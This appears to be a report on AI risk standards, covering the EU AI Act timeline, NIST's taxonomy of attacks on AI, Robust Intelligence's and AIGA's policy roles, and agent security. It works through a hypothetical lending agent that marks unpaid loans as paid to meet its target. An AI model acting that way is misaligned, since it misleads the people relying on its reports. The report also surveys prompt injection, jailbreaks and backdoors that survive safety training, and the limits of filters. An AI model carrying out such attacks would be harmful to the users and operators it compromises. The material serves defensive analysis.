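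The EU AI Act is in force, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened the Act's training duty, so companies must now support AI literacy among their staff instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it. Most of the Act's other rules already apply.

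Legislators postponed parts of the law partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Oshiba had described standards as a guide for companies while they waited for law, but in Europe the law came first.

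NIST is also revising the AI RMF, according to a notice on its website that gives no publication date. Until the revision appears, version 1.0 from January 2023 remains the one to use.

### What ISO certification would add

Oshiba mentioned neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 in the 2024 interview, his longest discussion of standards. Of the two, only ISO/IEC 42001 offers certification, and its legal value is currently limited. The legal defence it supported in Colorado no longer exists. In the EU, a system that complies with an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those standards.

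Certification is useful for checking how a company handles its test results. Suppose the lender's software reports that small changes in income flip too many loan grades. That report may sit unread. A certification auditor would ask who received it, what that person decided, and whether the lender had assessed the effect on applicants. Certificates normally last three years, with an audit every year, so the lender would have to keep producing this evidence.

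A certificate also helps buyers, who often cannot inspect a supplier's model. It would give them some evidence that the supplier has a working process for handling faults, but they would still have to test the model for their own use.

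## What Robust Intelligence contributed to standards

In August 2024 Oshiba told Help Net Security that five bodies had issued guidance on AI security: NIST, MITRE, OWASP, and the US and UK AI safety institutes. He added that Robust Intelligence "has contributed to the development of these standards". The claim is clearly true of NIST, because two Robust Intelligence employees co-wrote a NIST report. For the other four, the evidence mostly shows membership, a shared tool or joint research.

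| Body | The company's part | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Two employees co-wrote a report on attacks against AI | The report's author list |
| US AI Safety Institute | Joined a consortium of more than 200 organisations | NIST's member list |
| UK AI Safety Institute | The same two employees wrote the report's 2025 edition with one of the institute's researchers | The report's author list |
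| MITRE | Created a free database of model risks, which MITRE helped improve | MITRE's press release |
| OWASP | Contributed to lists of common threats | The company's own statement |

### The NIST report on adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI models and defences against them. NIST's report on the subject names and sorts the attacks so people who write standards and practice guides can use the same terms. The report is not a standard, and nobody has to follow it.

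Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence wrote the January 2024 edition (Vassilev et al., 2024). Anderson was Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer. According to Robust Intelligence (2024), the previous edition covered only predictive AI, such as a loan-grading model, and this one added generative AI.

The current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) came out in March 2025 and lists Fordyce and Anderson at Cisco. It has two new authors, Xander Davies of the UK institute and Maia Hamin of the US one, and all six authors contributed equally. Neither Oshiba nor Singer is an author of either edition.

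Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by asking five things:

- **System:** is the AI predictive or generative?
- **Stage:** does the attack happen while the model is in training or once it is in use?
- **Goal:** does the attacker want to make the system unavailable, make its output wrong, or extract private information? With generative AI, a fourth goal is misuse, such as getting a chatbot to produce harmful material.
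- **Access:** what can the attacker control, such as the training data or the model's inputs?
- **Knowledge:** how much does the attacker know about how the model works?

The Harvard loan experiment that Oshiba worked on as a student fits this scheme. The system is predictive and already in use, and the attacker wants it to give a wrong grade but controls only the details in an application. Some of the attacks needed more knowledge of the model than others.

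The scheme does not cover the corrupted employment field in the earlier example, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A company that based its whole risk register on their categories would therefore omit mistakes by its own engineers, which were what Oshiba's early customers feared most.

### Shared names in a risk register

Anderson said in the company's January 2024 post that taxonomies organise people's understanding of attacks and improve communication in a fast-moving field. Taxonomies can also change the numbers in a risk register.

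Suppose three teams at a lender each record one $30,000 chatbot incident a year. One team calls its incident a jailbreak, another a prompt hack and the third a policy bypass, so the risk register shows three small risks with three owners. If all three incidents were direct prompt injection, which comes from the user, the lender has one risk that costs $90,000 a year, and a single control might reduce all of it.

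Precise names also distinguish attacks that need different treatments. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads. The user is often the victim, so suspending abusive users would not help.

The 2025 edition gives each type of attack an identification number, which the lender could use to ask a supplier exactly what it had tested. (NIST has acknowledged an error on one page of this index, according to its publication record, so anyone copying the numbers should look for a correction.)

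The lender cannot determine from a shared vocabulary how likely an attack is or how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues give no advice on risk tolerance and deliberately leave open how organisations should decide whether to use AI given these attacks.

### The limits of known defences

Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". For many tasks, nobody has proven any learning algorithm secure. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack that their designers did not foresee. Researchers also test defences under such different assumptions that the results are hard to compare.

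Several of the limits they describe affect the controls that Oshiba recommended:

- **Filters.** Detecting an input that someone has altered to fool a model is as hard as building a model that the input cannot fool. Theoretical work also suggests that no model-based filter can stop every forbidden output.
- **Training.** If a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer does not remove the weakness.
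- **Scans before adoption.** A hidden malicious behaviour can survive safety training, and people cannot inspect a model's internal numbers as they inspect source code. A clean scan for harmful commands therefore does not show that the model is sound.

Making a model more robust may reduce its accuracy or fairness. For example, a lender that protects its loan model against applicants who misreport their income could assess honest applicants less well.

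Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, because it prevents many attacks and makes the rest harder to carry out. But they suggest that companies relying on a model for high-stakes decisions may need other measures. Designers can assume that some prompt injection attacks will succeed, and limit what a compromised model can access. The lender could use one model to read borrowers' letters and give only a different model permission to change accounts.

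Fordyce and Anderson signed this text while working for a company that sold automated red teaming and an AI firewall, which makes the text's caution more credible. They were less cautious in Cisco's post about the 2025 edition. There they recommended "a real-time prompt injection detection solution", which nearly describes the firewall, and did not mention the theoretical limits.

### The safety institutes, MITRE and OWASP

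The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, so Oshiba's list counts one agency twice. In February 2024, NIST (2024) named Robust Intelligence as a member of the institute's consortium, along with OpenAI, Pfizer and the New York Public Library. Robust Intelligence (2024) announced that it would contribute its expertise, but did not identify a document it would help write. A month later, in a post about a partnership with Hitachi Solutions, Robust Intelligence (2024) said it took part in policy discussions at the consortium, which goes beyond membership but is not drafting.

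The link with the UK institute may have been just beginning when Oshiba spoke. The 2025 edition of the NIST report cites web pages accessed on 13 and 22 August 2024, within two weeks of the interview, so work on it was probably under way. The UK institute lists the report by Vassilev and colleagues among its own research. The collaboration was with a UK researcher on an American report, and there is no sign that the company helped write separate UK guidance.

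MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Robust Intelligence called itself a founding member of ATLAS in its February 2024 announcement, but MITRE's own account describes a different project, the AI Risk Database. According to MITRE (2023), the company created the database in March 2023 to help organisations check publicly available models, then improved it with MITRE.

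Indiana University researchers worked on the database's automated checks, and Robust Intelligence (2023) said they were adding a way to scan the source code behind a model for publicly reported weaknesses. The university's Kelley School of Business says a gift from the company helped start the student research. The database is a tool for the first of Oshiba's four controls, checking a model's files before use, but it is not a standard.

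OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. The company said in the same February announcement that it regularly contributed to these lists, including the Top 10 for applications built on large language models. It did not say who took part or what they wrote, so the size of the contribution is unclear.

The announcement does not mention that the company commented on drafts of the AI RMF, though such a comment would have been worth including. The omission is only weak evidence that the company never filed one, because the announcement's list of contributions ends with "and more".

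### The Tokyo summit and AIGA

Robust Intelligence hosted its AI Risk Management Summit in Tokyo in late October 2023, with executives from 46 organisations. Masaaki Taira, who chaired the AI project team of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, opened the event, and Oshiba closed it.

During a panel discussion, the organisers announced the AI Governance Association (AIGA), an industry body meant to build a common understanding of AI governance and make proposals to policymakers. More than 25 companies had joined, and Robust Intelligence was to handle its administration.

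The company's summary does not describe Oshiba's part in founding AIGA. By 23 December 2025 he was one of its three representative directors, according to AIGA's slides of that date, along with an executive from the insurer Tokio Marine and the lawyer Hiroki Habuka. The slides also list him as director of AI engineering at Cisco, the same title as in The Org's directory. Hiroaki Sakuma, the head of AIGA's secretariat, used to work at Robust Intelligence.

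The company said in a March 2024 post that it also took part in policy discussions at the ruling party's project team. AIGA claims strong connections with the party and government ministries, and Sakuma presented to a government study group on data use in November 2025. These activities show that both organisations had access to policymakers, but not that either wrote any part of a law or official guideline.

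Robust Intelligence also had a commercial interest in AIGA's membership. Hitachi, an early member, had used the company's software since 2022, and the March post announced that Hitachi Solutions would distribute it. By late 2025 AIGA was less closely tied to one supplier, with 126 member companies and a board that included directors from Recruit, KDDI and the banking group MUFG.

### AIGA's survey of company practice

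AIGA built a self-assessment tool that covers 36 practices in five areas: rules, training, organisation, measures against specific risks, and transparency. In September 2025, 37 member companies used it to score themselves. All 37 used generative AI, and at nine of them some of the output reached people outside the company without a human check.

The average score was 2.50. AIGA's slides do not state the top of the scale, so the average alone says little. The pattern across the five areas is more useful:

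| Area | More advanced | Less advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Writing rules for AI use | Updating them as technology and law change |
| Training | Explaining the rules to staff | Defining the skills that governance requires |
| Organisation | Naming who is responsible | Planning for AI-specific incidents |
| Specific risks | Personal data and copyright | Technical defences against misuse and attacks |
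| Transparency | None singled out | Outside checks; governance across suppliers and users |

One company said it assessed risks only during planning and before launch, and was still considering regular checks afterwards. This supports Oshiba's argument for continued testing. Many of these companies had already done much of the governance work but lacked the technical part, which complicates the criticism that testing software leaves most of the NIST framework undone.

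The sample is small, and the scores are probably inflated. Fewer than a third of AIGA's members took part, they graded themselves, and companies that join a governance association are likely to be ahead of others. But that bias makes the low scores more believable.

### A formula for AI investment

In November 2025 AIGA published a strategy report for executives, with the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai among the experts involved. Its proposed method brings AI risk into an ordinary measure of investment performance, return on invested capital:

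Risk-adjusted return = (after-tax operating profit − probability of loss × size of loss) ÷ (invested capital + cost of extra controls)

Suppose a lender invests $1 million in a loan model that earns $200,000 a year after tax, a return of 20%. The corrupted employment field from the earlier example causes an expected loss of $40,000 a year, which lowers the return to 16%. A monthly check halves that loss to $20,000. If the check costs $100,000 to build, the return is $180,000 ÷ $1.1 million, or about 16.4%, slightly better than without the check. If it costs more than $125,000, the return falls below 16% and the check is not worth building.

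AIGA warns that treating all control costs as capital may make the result slightly too high. The error can be large for running costs. If the check cost $100,000 every year, the lender should subtract that from profit, and the return would fall to about 8% before tax.

This is the closest AIGA's work comes to Oshiba's case for managing AI like other business risks, although AIGA does not credit him with the method in the slides. The method has the same weakness regarding refused applicants, even though AIGA separates risks to the business from risks to society, such as discrimination.

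### AIGA in 2026

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026), which certifies financial risk managers, announced a partnership with AIGA on 9 June 2026. The two organisations planned to hold joint events and widen access in Japan to GARP's AI risk certificate, including through a Japanese-language version. The announcement quotes Sakuma, not Oshiba.

This could help with the lack of defined skills reported in AIGA's survey. But unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, the certificate covers only what an individual knows.

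AIGA and Japan's Trust & Safety Association also set up a research group on the safety of AI-generated content, according to PR Times' *AI Governance Association and Trust & Safety Association Jointly Establish Research Group* (2026). The group planned to first meet that June and later publish a report.

### Oshiba's forecast about AI agents

Help Net Security asked Oshiba about the next five to ten years, and he predicted that connected systems would attract attackers. He expected AI agents to carry out tasks such as booking flights, and said that security would have to adapt to new kinds of attack. The forecast was sensible but not very original, since the January 2024 edition of his colleagues' NIST report already covered indirect prompt injection.

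Securing agents became a pressing problem sooner than the question implied. On 8 January 2026, 17 months after the interview, NIST asked the public for advice on it. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes three sources of new risk: hostile data in training or use, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that cause harm even though nobody has tampered with them.

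Oshiba's forecast was about attackers, so it did not include the last of these. If a lender tells an agent to reduce the number of overdue loans, the agent might mark unpaid loans as paid. A firewall that looks for hostile instructions would miss this, because the lender's instruction was not hostile.

Cisco filed a response. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) list it among more than 80 substantive comments and note that it addresses all five groups of questions. They do not name the people who wrote it, and nothing connects Oshiba with it.

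The most common request in the filings was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks, including the AI RMF, instead of creating a new one. Several companies also wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, such as a payment limit that an agent cannot change. In NIST's summary, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Oshiba has similarly compared AI security with early cybersecurity.

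Wallsten and Lam also explain why it matters which companies help write standards. Even a voluntary standard can favour businesses whose products already fit it, because courts, government buyers and insurers may treat it as the normal level of care. They currently see little danger of one company controlling the rules for agents, since the comments came from many parts of the industry. The NIST report that Fordyce and Anderson co-wrote carries less of this risk than a standard requiring an AI firewall would, because it mainly names attacks and any competitor can use those names.
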